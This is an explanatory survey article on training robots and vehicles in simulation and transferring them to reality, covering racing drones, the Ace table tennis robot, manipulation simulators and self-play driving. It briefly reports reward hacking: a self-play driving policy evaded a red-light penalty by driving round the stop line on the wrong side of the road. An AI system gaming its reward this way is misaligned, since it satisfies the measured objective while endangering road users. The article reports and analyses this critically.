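A drone racing against several others needs a policy that accounts for them. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to do this by self-play. The opponents were earlier versions of the agent 75% of the time and otherwise came from a fixed set of 20 other policies, some of which ignored other drones completely.

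The simulator also needed a new effect, because each drone pushes air downwards and disturbs any drone below it. Geles and colleagues made each simulated rotor release 96 particles per step and computed the wind at any point from nearby particles, a method they call a very coarse approximation. The policies still flew real drones without further training on real flights, though the model of a single drone's motion already used real data.

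The real races took place on a 75-metre track with seven gates, and the human pilot was again Marvin Schaepper. Completion is the share of a three-lap race (21 gates) that a drone flew before crashing.

| Race | Agents' average completion | Schaepper's average completion |
|---|---|---|
| Time trial, flying alone | 100% | 100% |
| One agent against Schaepper (5 races) | 100% | 53% |
| Three agents against Schaepper (4 races) | 92% | 58% |
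| Four agents, no human | 91% | – |

A 42-camera motion-capture system gave the agents the position and velocity of every drone in the race, while Schaepper saw only what his own camera showed. This large advantage let the agents track drones behind them, which matters a great deal for avoiding collisions. The completion rates are therefore weak evidence of how well drones that rely on their own cameras would do in a crowd.

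The start may also have helped the agents. Geles and colleagues delayed them by a random 50 to 250 milliseconds to imitate human reaction times, but the agents started from a hover, while Schaepper chose to start from a podium. In time trials, the agents beat his best first lap by 1.1 seconds and his best three-lap time by 1.0 seconds. Once both were flying at speed, their best laps were 5.10 and 5.19 seconds, so almost all of the agents' lead came from the start. Schaepper said that falling behind early forces a pilot to take risks.

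The choice of training opponents mattered a lot in simulated races. In four-drone races, policies that had trained alone had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate. Policies that had trained together in a group avoided one another almost perfectly, but their completion rate fell to about 60% when each raced against copies of itself, because they had adapted to particular partners. The physics was no less accurate in the races that went badly. Those policies lacked practice against varied opponents, which self-play against a wider set supplied.

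### Ace

In table tennis the opponent chooses where the ball goes. A ball can travel at more than 20 metres per second and spin about 160 times a second, and players often have less than half a second between shots. According to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), earlier robots often faced beginners or amateurs, with modified equipment that limited speed and spin. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) describes Ace, a robot arm with eight joints that Sony AI built to play with standard equipment under official rules.

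Ace learned to rally entirely in simulation, one shot at a time:

1. The simulator launches a ball towards the robot, drawing its speed, spin and direction from distributions based on human and artificial shots.
2. The policy receives recent measurements of the ball with added noise, delays and gaps, like those from Ace's real cameras. Every 32 milliseconds it chooses a target position and speed for each joint.
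3. A separate planner turns these targets into a smooth movement and blocks any that would lead to a collision.
4. The shot ends when the robot hits or misses the ball. The reward depends on whether the ball would land on the other side of the table and, for different skills, on features such as its spin or landing point.

A second network, used in training but not in matches, evaluates the policy's actions using the ball's exact simulated state. It can therefore give accurate feedback while the policy learns to act on imperfect measurements.

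Practising single shots avoids the need to simulate the opponent's reply, but the agent then can't train directly on winning or losing points. Dürr and colleagues had to reward good returns instead, and they call modelling human behaviour a key challenge. More accurate ball physics would not let the agent train on points.

In April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite amateurs, who had each trained seriously for more than ten years. It lost both matches against professionals, winning one game of seven. Its winning shots were no faster than its other returns, whereas the humans' winning shots were faster and had more spin than their average shot. Ace won mainly by returning the ball consistently.

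A year later, between February and April 2026, Ace played eight professionals and won at least one match against seven of them, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). It won every match against Miyuu Kihara, then ranked 26th in the world among women, and Miu Hirano, who had once ranked fifth. Hirano estimated that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men.

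Five of the nine sessions were internal assessments without outside umpires. In the other four, Ace won all its matches against Kihara and Hirano, half of those against Igarashi and a third of those against Ryuzaki. Three of the seven players it beat had once had a world ranking but no longer did. Ono, the only one of the eight opponents Ace never beat, had the lowest career-best ranking, 296th. World rankings are therefore a poor guide to who can beat Ace. Hirano thought that male players with stronger serves or more power might get through its defence.

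Between the two sets of matches, Sony improved the simulator's physics, but it also enlarged the networks, fitted stronger motors, made the robot lighter, sped up ball detection and added professionals' shots to the training data. The wins alone therefore don't show how much the better physics contributed.

### The physics of the ball

Conti, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis*, describe the improved physics, which they developed using recordings of 277 games. In flight, three forces act on the ball:

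$$m\,a = -\tfrac12 C_D\,\rho A\,|v|\,v \;+\; C_M\,\rho V\,(\omega \times v) \;+\; m g$$

The first force is drag, which slows the ball. The second is the Magnus force, which pushes a spinning ball at right angles to its path, so topspin makes it dip, and the third is gravity. Here $m$ is the ball's mass, $a$ its acceleration, $v$ its velocity, $\omega$ its spin, $A$ its cross-section, $V$ its volume and $\rho$ the density of the air. The coefficients $C_D$ and $C_M$ have to come from measurements.

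A widely used model from 2011 treats both coefficients as constants, which works for gentle play. Conti and colleagues found that they change with speed and spin. By their fitted values, the Magnus force on a ball travelling at 13.5 metres per second is about 1.2 times the ball's weight at 40 turns a second and about 1.1 times at 80. With a constant coefficient, doubling the spin would double the force, so an agent trained with it would greatly overestimate how much a fast topspin shot dips.

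When the ball hits the table, it may slide or grip, which affects how much of its spin turns into forward speed. A hard impact also makes the hollow ball buckle and lose energy. In the model, a ball that hits the table with a downward speed of $v_z$ metres per second rebounds at a fraction $0.98 - 0.02\,v_z$ of that speed, before a small correction. That fraction is 94% at 2 metres per second and 86% at 6.

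The racket is the hardest part to simulate, because its layers of rubber and wood deform on impact and its surface isn't uniform. Conti and colleagues start with a formula that has five fitted numbers. They add a residual model, a neural network that predicts the formula's error from the point of contact and the ball's velocity and spin relative to the racket. For impacts unlike any in the recordings, this correction fades out, leaving only the formula. That prevents wildly wrong corrections but leaves the simulator less accurate for unusual shots.

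The new flight model has a median error of 8.1 millimetres over a recorded flight, compared with 15.8 for the 2011 model and 9.7 for the model used for the April 2025 matches. These figures slightly understate the errors, because Conti and colleagues first removed flights that their model fitted with an error above 20 millimetres. They attribute most of those cases to labelling mistakes.

A stricter test is to predict where the ball will land after the robot hits it. The median error fell from 37 centimetres with the 2011 model to 15. Conti and colleagues describe this as the difference between only returning the ball and being able to aim at parts of the table. A quarter of the predictions were still wrong by about 25 centimetres or more. Errors in predicting the ball's flight are usually below 2 centimetres, so nearly all of the remaining error comes from the racket. Predictions are worst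 for hits far from the racket's centre, where the ball may strike an edge or a raised logo. The robot's estimate of its racket's position can also be wrong by about 8 millimetres.

Ace can partly correct for errors in flight by measuring the ball again and adjusting its swing. It can't correct for an error at impact, because it has no control over the ball after contact. Simulator accuracy therefore matters most for racket contact.

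### Opponents who look for errors

Unlike a gust of wind hitting a drone, a table tennis player looks for an opponent's weaknesses. Suppose a robot misses 5% of ordinary shots and half of all heavy backspin shots, because its simulator modeled backspin badly. If one shot in 50 has heavy backspin, the robot misses about 6% of shots overall. Once an opponent notices and plays heavy backspin half the time, the robot misses more than 27%, even though the simulator is as accurate as before.

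Conti and colleagues give this as a reason to model the whole range of speeds and spins in professional play. The argument is sound, but the matches hardly tested it. Most of the professionals faced Ace in only one session, with little time to search for weaknesses. Shiomi, the one who came back, lost three-quarters of the matches in the first session and all of them in the second, about three weeks later. A few sessions can't rule out a weakness like KataGo's, given how long that one went undiscovered.

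Finding such a weakness would also be harder than in Go. An attacker trained against a copy of Ace in Sony's simulator could find flaws in the policy, but errors in the simulated ball physics would show up only in real play, because Ace was trained on the same physics.

### Sensors and reaction times

Swift took 40 milliseconds to respond to what its sensors measured, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. At 22 metres per second, roughly the top speed on its track, a drone flies about 4 metres in the 180 milliseconds between those two reaction times. Swift's inertial sensor also measured accelerations that a pilot on the ground can't feel. But its camera took only 30 images a second, a quarter of the rate of the pilots' cameras.

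Reaction time at the start explains only part of Swift's speed. It took off an average of 120 milliseconds before the pilots, but its best race was half a second faster than theirs. Kaufmann and colleagues found that it also flew tighter turns. They hypothesize that it plans further ahead than human pilots, who look at most one gate ahead.

Ace's advantage in sensing was larger. Nine cameras around the court located the ball 200 times a second, to within 3 millimetres on average. Three more tracked the logo printed on the ball to measure its spin, which human players have to judge by eye. In 2025 Ace took about 20 milliseconds to measure the ball, choose an action and start moving, plus up to 32 milliseconds waiting for the next decision. When one ball clipped the net, Ace began to change its swing 49 milliseconds later and returned the ball.

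Quick reactions therefore also make up for some simulator error. Net contacts are rare and hard to simulate, but a policy that detects the ball's new path early enough can treat it as another incoming shot. Ace may also have benefited from being unfamiliar to its opponents. Hirano said she reads human opponents' emotions and expectations but could read neither in the robot. Human players, however, can watch an opponent prepare a shot, while Ace's rally policy receives data only about the ball and the robot's own body.

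### What made the corrections cheap

Swift's residual models needed less than a minute of flight because the drone kept repeating the same lap. A thousand recorded moments cover one track closely enough that a new moment usually resembles a recorded one. A table tennis opponent can vary the speed, spin, direction and height of every shot, and Conti and colleagues had about 58,000 recorded flights and 11,000 racket contacts. Even so, each contact involves only a ball and one other surface, and a short formula already predicts most of what happens.

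Researchers could also measure what the simulator got wrong, using motion capture for Swift and the court's cameras for Ace. The Delft team did this with less equipment by measuring against the gates, whose size and shape they knew. Crashes and repairs often shifted the drone's camera, so the team would fly a lap with one of its safer networks and then search for the camera angle that made the predicted outlines of the gates best match the images. In tests on simulated flights, this recovered the angle to within about a degree.

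The measurements stayed valid because the venue and equipment did not change. Swift's perception system depends on the track looking as it did in training, and a change in lighting can make it fail. The fitted numbers for Ace's racket apply to one combination of rubber, wood and ball, and would have to be fitted again for new equipment. These limits are manageable for a sport with standard equipment, but much less so for a household or factory robot that encounters new objects every day.

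Only human behaviour remained hard to model. Sony updated Ace's practice shots with recordings from matches, and Sony AI says Ace had to play progressively stronger people to collect data on how they play. The simulator can replay a professional's serve millions of times, but a professional has to hit it on a real court first.

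## Robots that handle objects

Handling objects is harder to simulate than flight because small errors in simulating contact can turn a success into a failure. A robot that stacks plates or plugs in a charger has to press, slide and hold objects for seconds at a time, and usually nobody has measured the objects beforehand. By comparison, a table tennis ball touches the racket for about a thousandth of a second, and a racing drone normally touches only air.

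### Pushing a plug into a socket

Suppose a robot arm pushes a plug with a single round prong straight at a socket. The hole has a sloping rim that guides the prong inwards if it is no more than 1 millimetre off target. A prong that is 0.9 millimetres off lands on the slope and can slide in, but one that is 1.1 millimetres off hits the flat face of the socket and won't go in however hard the arm pushes.

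Even on the slope, the prong may stick. Suppose the slope makes an angle $\theta$ with the direction of the push, and the arm can give way sideways. A push of force $F$ has a part $F\cos\theta$ that drives the prong along the slope and a part $F\sin\theta$ that presses it against the slope. Friction can resist with up to $\mu$ times the pressing part, where $\mu$ depends on the two surfaces. The prong therefore slides only if

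$$F\cos\theta > \mu F\sin\theta, \quad \text{or} \quad \mu < \frac{1}{\tan\theta}$$

For a slope at 60 degrees, the prong slides only if the friction coefficient is below 0.58. A simulated prong with a coefficient of 0.5 slides in, while a real one with 0.6 sticks. Pushing harder doesn't help, because the pushing force $F$ cancels out.

Errors in flight usually have more gradual effects. A drone with 5% too little thrust drifts off its path and can steer back. When objects touch, forces switch on and off almost instantly, so an error that crosses a threshold changes what happens next. The plug may twist in the gripper or jam at an angle, leaving the robot in a situation it may never have practised.

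Simulators also treat contact crudely. They advance time in small steps, so two objects can overlap at the end of a step, and the simulator then pushes them apart with a force whose stiffness someone has to choose. *Real2Render2Real* (2025) points out that many common simulators violate conservation of energy or momentum, and that developers often have to tune contact properties by hand. Shapes are approximate too, because most simulators build objects from convex pieces, which make overlaps quick to compute. A convex piece has no hollows, so a single piece wrapped around the socket would close its hole.

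Soft objects are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid plug, but a simulated towel may need thousands of points, and it touches itself whenever it folds. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, says simulated physics doesn't always capture flexible objects and rapidly changing contacts. *ComSim* (2026) adds that simulated sensors and images still differ from real ones. Every home also has its own cupboards, crockery and lighting to simulate.

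### How well simulated scores predict real ones

Researchers can test a simulator by running the same policies in it and on a real robot. Recent tests mostly use *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take camera images and an instruction, such as "put the marker in the cup", and output arm movements. Examples are π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence and GR00T from NVIDIA.

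Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, describe a system, developed largely at NVIDIA, that turns a video of a real scene into a simulation. They compared real and simulated success on seven tasks. For stacking dishes, the results were:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |

The simulator greatly understated every success rate, yet the correlation between the two columns is 0.88. The formula for correlation explains how this is possible:

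$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is policy $i$'s real success rate, $y_i$ is its simulated rate, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages. Subtracting the averages removes any constant error, and dividing by the spread removes any constant factor. A simulator whose success rates were all exactly a third of the real ones would therefore score 1. The correlation of 0.88 is also weak evidence by itself, because with only three policies, unrelated scores would give a correlation that high about one time in six.

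Across all seven tasks, the average correlation was 0.91. On the four easier tasks, which five policies attempted, the real and simulated success rates were often close. For example, π0.5 put a marker in a cup in 92% of real trials and 88% of simulated ones. On the three harder tasks, the simulator understated the performance of every policy that ever succeeded in reality. π0.5 scored 48% at throwing away rubbish in reality and 4% in simulation.

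This may be partly because small errors compound over several steps. A robot that completes each of four steps 95% of the time finishes the task 81% of the time. If a simulator lowers the success rate of each step to 75%, the robot finishes only 32% of the time. When Ranawaka and colleagues started the simulated dish-stacking task with some of the steps already done, π0's success rate rose from 34% to 64%.

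### When the ranking fails

Whether a simulator ranks policies correctly depends on whether its errors affect them all similarly. Suppose two robots aim at the socket, and only sideways errors matter. The steady robot's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 millimetres, and the shaky robot's have a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. A fault in the simulated camera images shifts both robots' aim to the right by the same amount.

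| Shift in simulation | Steady robot succeeds | Shaky robot succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in reality | 95% | 68% |
| 0.5 mm | 84% | 62% |
| 1 mm | 50% | 48% |
| 1.5 mm | 16% | 30% |

With a shift of 1 millimetre, the steady robot still ranks first in the simulator, but its success rate there is about half its real one. With a shift of 1.5 millimetres, the shaky robot ranks first because it sometimes hits by luck, while the steady one consistently misses.

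Ranawaka and colleagues found a similar reversal in PolaRiS, a rival simulator based on real scenes. Of five policies tested on putting a cup in a bowl, GR00T N1.6 had the lowest success rate in the real world (68%) and the highest in simulation (76%). The test may have understated how well PolaRiS can work, because it gives better results when policies first get a little practice in it, and these policies had none.

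*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with the same real tests. Five policies attempted nine tabletop tasks while the researchers changed the lighting or image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the objects. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if the simulator ranks the policies in the same order as the real tests and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Swapping two neighbouring policies in a ranking of five lowers it from 1 to 0.9.

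| Simulator | Images | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested | 0.40 |

A developer could therefore pick a different policy as the best depending on the simulator. But the policies' ranking in the real tests is also uncertain, because each policy made only five real attempts per task under each kind of change, or about 45 in all. With that many attempts, a policy that truly succeeds 60% of the time would finish behind one that succeeds 50% of the time in about one comparison in six. The researchers say their results aren't a definitive ranking of simulators.

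They also found that a little practice in REALM made its scores more informative. After training on ten simulated demonstrations per task, the policies' average rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.88. After twenty, the policies' relative weaknesses matched reality less well than with no practice. The researchers suggest that too much practice fits a policy to the simulator's fixed tasks, making the policy less sensitive to changes such as new wording.

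### Where the errors concentrate

The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, tests one policy on eight tasks instead of ranking several policies on the same task, so its correlations show how well the simulator predicts which tasks the robot fails more often. The developers first adjusted the simulated arm's controls until its movements matched the real arm's to within millimetres. For five general tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket, the correlation between real and simulated success was 0.96. Adding three tasks that need precision, such as sliding a ring onto a rod, lowered it to 0.74. The correlation was 0.84 for a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks.

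One of the precision tasks was to place a pair of glasses on a shelf. The policy, trained only on real demonstrations, succeeded 70% of the time in reality and never in simulation. In simulation, its first attempt often failed, and the legs of the glasses could then fold, a situation the demonstrations hadn't covered.

A robot can behave differently in simulation and in reality even when its success rates are similar. The same policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot picked up the spoon smoothly on the first try. The simulated robot needed about ten tries in the example shown and had similar trouble in nearly every run. Retrying makes up for simulator error when a failed attempt leaves the object much as it was. A spoon usually stays within reach after a failed attempt, but if the legs of a pair of glasses fold, the robot needs a different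 grip.

### Rebuilding real scenes

One strategy for training robots is to rebuild real scenes as simulations and generate practice there. SimFoundry does this in four steps:

1. Vision models find the objects in a video and estimate how far away they are.
2. Other models generate a three-dimensional shape for each object and work out how parts such as drawers move.
3. A general-purpose model, Google's Gemini, estimates each object's mass and friction.
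4. A physics program separates overlapping objects, setting their speeds to zero after every step so that they don't fly apart.

The whole process takes about five minutes per object. Step 3 is a guess from appearance, which may be accurate enough for lifting a cup, but for the plug it could easily fall on the wrong side of the friction limit. SimFoundry then creates variants of the scene with different objects, layouts and tasks, a form of domain randomization that can change a mug's handle as well as its weight.

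A two-armed robot trained from scratch on these simulations put a real pot on a stove 99% of the time. With pots it had never seen, it succeeded 14% of the time after training on one simulated pot and 64% after training on ten. The results for throwing away rubbish were much worse. A policy trained only on the original objects succeeded in 97% of simulated attempts but no real ones. Training on nine variants as well raised real success to 28%.

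The simulator therefore overstated this policy's success, although it had understated the policies trained on real data. The same thing happened when Ranawaka and colleagues trained π0.5 for two tasks on simulated demonstrations, real demonstrations or both:

| Demonstrations | Putting away a marker: simulated | Putting away a marker: real | Throwing away rubbish: simulated | Throwing away rubbish: real |
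|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 60% | 20% | 48% | 20% |
| Real | 20% | 60% | 4% | 48% |
| Both | 60% | 92% | 60% | 96% |

Each policy did better in the world it had trained in, so a simulator that ranks real-trained policies well can still mislead a developer who trains a policy inside it. Training on both simulated and real data worked best, with a real-world success rate above 90% on both tasks. Before this training, all three versions had learned from a large collection of real robot data, so even the "simulated" row isn't a test of simulation alone.

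World Labs, which builds generative models of three-dimensional scenes, reports robot policies trained without any real-world data. Its *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes robots that plugged and unplugged cables, moved test tubes into tight holders and picked single pencils from a pile. Each worked for an hour without human intervention. These are some of the strongest results for simulation in this field, because cables bend and plugging them in requires sustained contact, both of which are hard to simulate.

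But World Labs doesn't give the number of attempts or the success rate for these runs, and a robot can work for an hour without help while failing and retrying many times. Although the policies trained without real data, the company built the simulations by recording the robot, the objects and demonstrations of the task. It then compares the same movements in simulation and reality.

### Learning from real robots

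The other strategy relies mainly on data from real robots. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, defends it in *Sporks of AGI* (2025). He compares substitutes for real robot data, such as simulation and videos of people, to a spork, which can be used as a spoon or a fork but doesn't work very well as either.

Levine mainly argues that substitutes for real data become less useful as models improve. A powerful model can tell simulated images and movements from real ones, so it can learn one behaviour for the simulator and another for reality. Developers can hide the differences from the model, but that also removes information it needs to act well. Levine accepts substitutes as a supplement to real data but not as a replacement.

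SimFoundry's results fit that conclusion, since adding simulated demonstrations to real ones helped a great deal, but they don't test the reason behind it. Testing that would require training larger and larger models on the same mixture to see whether the benefit of the simulated part shrinks. Simulators are improving too, so the differences between simulation and reality may become harder to detect, even for a better model. The World Labs results are evidence against a strong version of Levine's view, but each of those policies does one job, while Levine is mainly concerned with general-purpose robots.

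The best evidence for training on real data in these tests comes from π0.5, which learned largely from real robots. Without any training on either task, it put a cup in a bowl in 100% of real attempts and a marker in a cup in 92%. It was less reliable at clearing a table, succeeding in 40% of attempts.

Collecting such data is slow. People usually steer the robot remotely, and the RAI Institute notes that they often can't feel the forces involved, which makes it hard to record movements as fast and skilful as a person's own. Levine said on the podcast Automated that building more capable robot models now takes industrial effort as well as laboratory science.

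It is cheaper to collect demonstrations without a robot. For *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) recorded people using a handheld gripper with an iPhone attached. They collected 23 hours of demonstrations in 424 settings and trained separate policies for picking up objects, opening doors and drawers, and closing them. A person or another model selects the point where the gripper should make contact, and the policy takes that point as input. In new places and with new objects, the robot picked up 83% of objects on the first try, opened 81% of doors and drawers, and closed 96%.

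On a different arm, the picking policy succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 25% for π0.5. That comparison is between a specialist and a generalist with different grippers and cameras, so it is weak evidence about the value of the data. Levine also counts handheld grippers among the substitutes. Still, the result shows that a robot can learn to handle contact from real physics without a simulator or large amounts of robot data.

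Cui and colleagues still used a simulator to find failures and choose between versions of their policy. The simulator sacrificed realistic images for speed and a large variety of objects. They sent four versions to an evaluator who hadn't seen the simulated scores, and the real results closely tracked those scores. The simulated success rates, 80% for their picking policy and 21% for π0.5, were also close to the real ones. A rough simulator was enough here, but four versions of one policy are a small test, and picking things up tolerates more error than plugging them in.

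### Variety and the cost of setting up tasks

More accurate physics won't by itself prepare a robot for unfamiliar conditions. X2Real separates this problem from simulator accuracy by testing policies in one simulator, both under conditions like those in training and under unfamiliar ones. The best policy's overall success rate fell from 54% in familiar conditions to 34% in unfamiliar ones. Its success rate fell from 90% to zero for putting a cup on a plate, and from 90% to 2.5% for opening a door. The policies had trained on demonstrations from the same simulator, so a gap between simulation and reality can't explain the drop.

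Variety within one set of training tasks doesn't necessarily help much on other tasks either. Ranawaka and colleagues trained π0.5 on 13 simulated tasks in one cluttered scene. In the real world, it succeeded 45% of the time on those tasks, compared with 28% for a version trained only on data from real robots. On seven tasks left out of training, the success rates were 29% and 26%.

Somebody also has to set up each task so that an agent can learn it. Park, Margolis and Agrawal, in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (2024), call this work *environment shaping* and consider it the main bottleneck in applying reinforcement learning to many robot tasks. It includes choosing what the robot observes, which actions it can take, what it is rewarded for and how the difficulty increases. They argue that most practitioners spend their time adjusting these choices rather than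 the learning algorithm, and designing a single reward function can take weeks.

If the robot earns a reward only for fully inserting the plug, it may never do so by chance, as with the combination lock. If it earns reward for bringing the prong closer to the hole, it may learn to press the prong against the flat face, 1.1 millimetres off target, because backing away to try again would temporarily reduce the reward. A developer could start training with the plug half inserted and gradually move the starting point back, but other tasks would need their own solutions. The developer would have to make all these choices even with an exact simulator.

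Some of this work is becoming automatic. In SimFoundry, a language model proposes tasks for a scene and writes tests for success, such as whether the marker is inside the cup. The policies learn by copying demonstrations, so training needs no reward function. People still provide 10 to 15 demonstrations for a typical task, and software turns these into a much larger set. For some tasks, X2Real generates the demonstrations with a motion planner and checks each stage automatically. These tests work well when success depends on where objects end up, but it is much harder to write a test for whether a shirt is neatly folded or groceries are sensibly packed.

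## Self-driving cars

Engineers can simulate how a car moves in ordinary driving quite accurately, but a driving simulator also has to model how other people behave. If a car edges forward at a junction, an oncoming driver may brake, swerve or speed up to close the gap, and nobody has equations that reliably predict which. An agent trained with unrealistic simulated drivers learns to expect the wrong reactions.

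### Gigaflow

One way around the problem is to have the agent play all the other road users too. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy this way in Gigaflow, a simulator they built at Apple. They used no recordings of human driving.

Gigaflow runs 38,400 small worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. Each agent receives numerical data instead of camera images. The data describe the lanes, road edges and traffic lights, as well as the position, size and speed of up to 20 nearby road users. Every 0.3 seconds, the agent picks one of 12 combinations of changes to its forward and sideways acceleration. It earns reward for reaching points on its route and loses reward for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres.

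One small neural network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. The simulator varies their behavior through domain randomization, a technique also used to vary physical properties such as friction. It gives each agent its own size and random reward weights, so one driver loses a lot of reward in a collision and another loses very little, and a few drivers will go against the traffic. Agents can't see each other's weights or destinations. The simulator also makes up to 5% of agents occasionally blind to other vehicles and makes up to 10% brake hard for no reason.

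Training covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days and cost under $8,000, or less than $5 per million km. Gigaflow simulates 7.2 million km of driving an hour, while the robotaxi company Waymo has reported that its fleet drives over 4 million miles (6.4 million km) a week.

Gigaflow is fast partly because it is simplified. *SHRED* (2026), a later self-play project, points out that Gigaflow uses the same vehicle model for all road users, so its pedestrians move like very small cars.

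### Tests in other simulators

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy in three simulators that other groups had built, without training it in any of them. The scores are out of 100.

| Simulator | Other vehicles | Previous best | Gigaflow policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Follow rules, with scripted hazards | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan | Follow rules, from recorded starting positions | 92.2 | 93.8 |
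| Waymax | Follow rules, along recorded paths | 94.3 | 99.2 |

In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them all and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. They attributed 104 to the simulated traffic, for instance because a car swerved into the policy's path, and found that the other 78 were already under way when the scenario started. They were judging their own policy, but if they are roughly right, better simulated traffic would now improve results on this test more than a better policy would.

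Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also ran Gigaflow with every car set to put safety first. The cars averaged over 3 million km between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison favors the policy, because the only other drivers were cautious copies of it. The researchers tested only in simulation and accept that they can't yet make claims about real roads.

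### Rules that work only among copies

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's approach, aiming to run a policy in a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They used networks a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and much less training. On one set of CARLA routes, their transformer scored 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's policy.

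The team could fix the errors in vehicle physics fairly easily. Early agents took sharp bends at impossible speeds until the team limited the tyres' grip. The agents also made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the team randomly varied the car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training.

Traffic rules were harder for the policy to learn. The training simulator represented a red light as a line across the incoming lane, and the policy sometimes avoided the penalty by driving round the line on the wrong side of the road. This reward hacking accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed. Most of the rest arose because the two simulators defined a violation differently.

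In another test, two copies of the policy approached the same junction or roundabout, one on the main road and the other on a side road where it should give way. They never collided in 63 encounters, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. When Sisask and colleagues hid the give-way line, the outcome changed in only one encounter, so the copies had evidently settled on some other rule, much as copies of a Hanabi program develop private signals. That rule prevents crashes in self-play, but it could cause them with human drivers in Tartu, who would expect to go first on the main road.

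A penalty for failing to give way might help, but Sisask and colleagues haven't found a general method to determine whether a car gave way.

### Replayed traffic and reactive traffic

Developers can put real human behaviour into a simulator by replaying recorded traffic. The driving policy takes the place of one recorded car, and everyone else repeats what they did in the recording. The replay becomes unrealistic when the policy does something the original driver did not, because the other road users can't react to it.

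Suppose a recording shows two cars travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and the front car goes straight through a junction. In the replay, a policy controls the front car and brakes at 3 metres per second squared for an amber light. The car behind keeps its recorded speed, so the gap after $t$ seconds is $20 - 1.5t^2$ metres, and it hits the front car after 3.7 seconds, although a real driver would have braked. Replay can also hide bad driving. If a driver in the recording slowed to let the original car merge, the replayed car will slow for any policy, even one that cuts in aggressively.

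The usual alternative is a formula that reacts. In the Intelligent Driver Model, which nuPlan and Waymax use in different variants, a car's acceleration is

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

where $v$ is its speed, $v_0$ the speed it wants, $s$ the gap to whatever is ahead, $s^*$ the gap it considers safe, and $a$ its maximum acceleration. At 80% of its desired speed and with twice the safe gap, it accelerates at about a third of the maximum. If the gap shrinks to half the safe one, it brakes 3.4 times as hard as it can accelerate. But it doesn't hesitate, wave anyone through or look at a phone.

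Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used a small amount of recorded driving to steer self-play towards human habits. They first trained a network $\tau$ to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained a policy $\pi$ by self-play, adding a penalty for departing from the imitator:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\sum_a \tau(a\mid o)\,\ln\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}\Big]$$

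Here $o$ is what the car observes, $a$ is an action, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the imitator would wait 90% of the time and go 10%, a policy with the same probabilities has no penalty, while one with the probabilities reversed has a penalty of about $1.8\lambda$.

The policy caused a collision in 0.7% of scenarios with replayed human traffic, compared with 2.1% after self-play alone. A leading imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving caused a collision in 1.6% of scenarios. Using 30 hours of recordings instead of 30 minutes made no clear difference.

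The policy left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, up from 0.6%, which offsets part of the reduction in collisions. All versions also took their maps, starting positions and destinations from real recordings, so they used more real data than the 30 minutes. The replayed road users can't react, so the test doesn't show how real drivers would respond to the policy.

### How realistic the simulated people are

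The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores simulated road users against recorded traffic. Entrants receive 1.1 seconds of a real scene and must simulate the next 8 seconds for up to 128 road users. They do this 32 times per scene (*ECoSim*, 2026) because people could plausibly have behaved in more than one way.

The organisers then use those 32 futures to estimate how likely the recorded behaviour was. Suppose a real car was travelling at 9 metres per second after three seconds. If 8 of the 32 futures give it roughly that speed, the estimated likelihood is about a quarter. The organisers repeat this for features such as acceleration, distance to other road users, collisions and distance to the road edge, and combine the results into a score between 0 and 1. The 2025 version also counts traffic-light violations, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement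 Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced the SMART-R1 model. The scoring changes every year, so only scores from the same version are comparable.

| Simulated road users | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stands still | 2023 | 0.50 |
| Gigaflow policy | 2023 | 0.62 |
| Best imitation model in Gigaflow's comparison | 2023 | 0.66 |
| The recorded traffic itself | 2023 | 0.72 |
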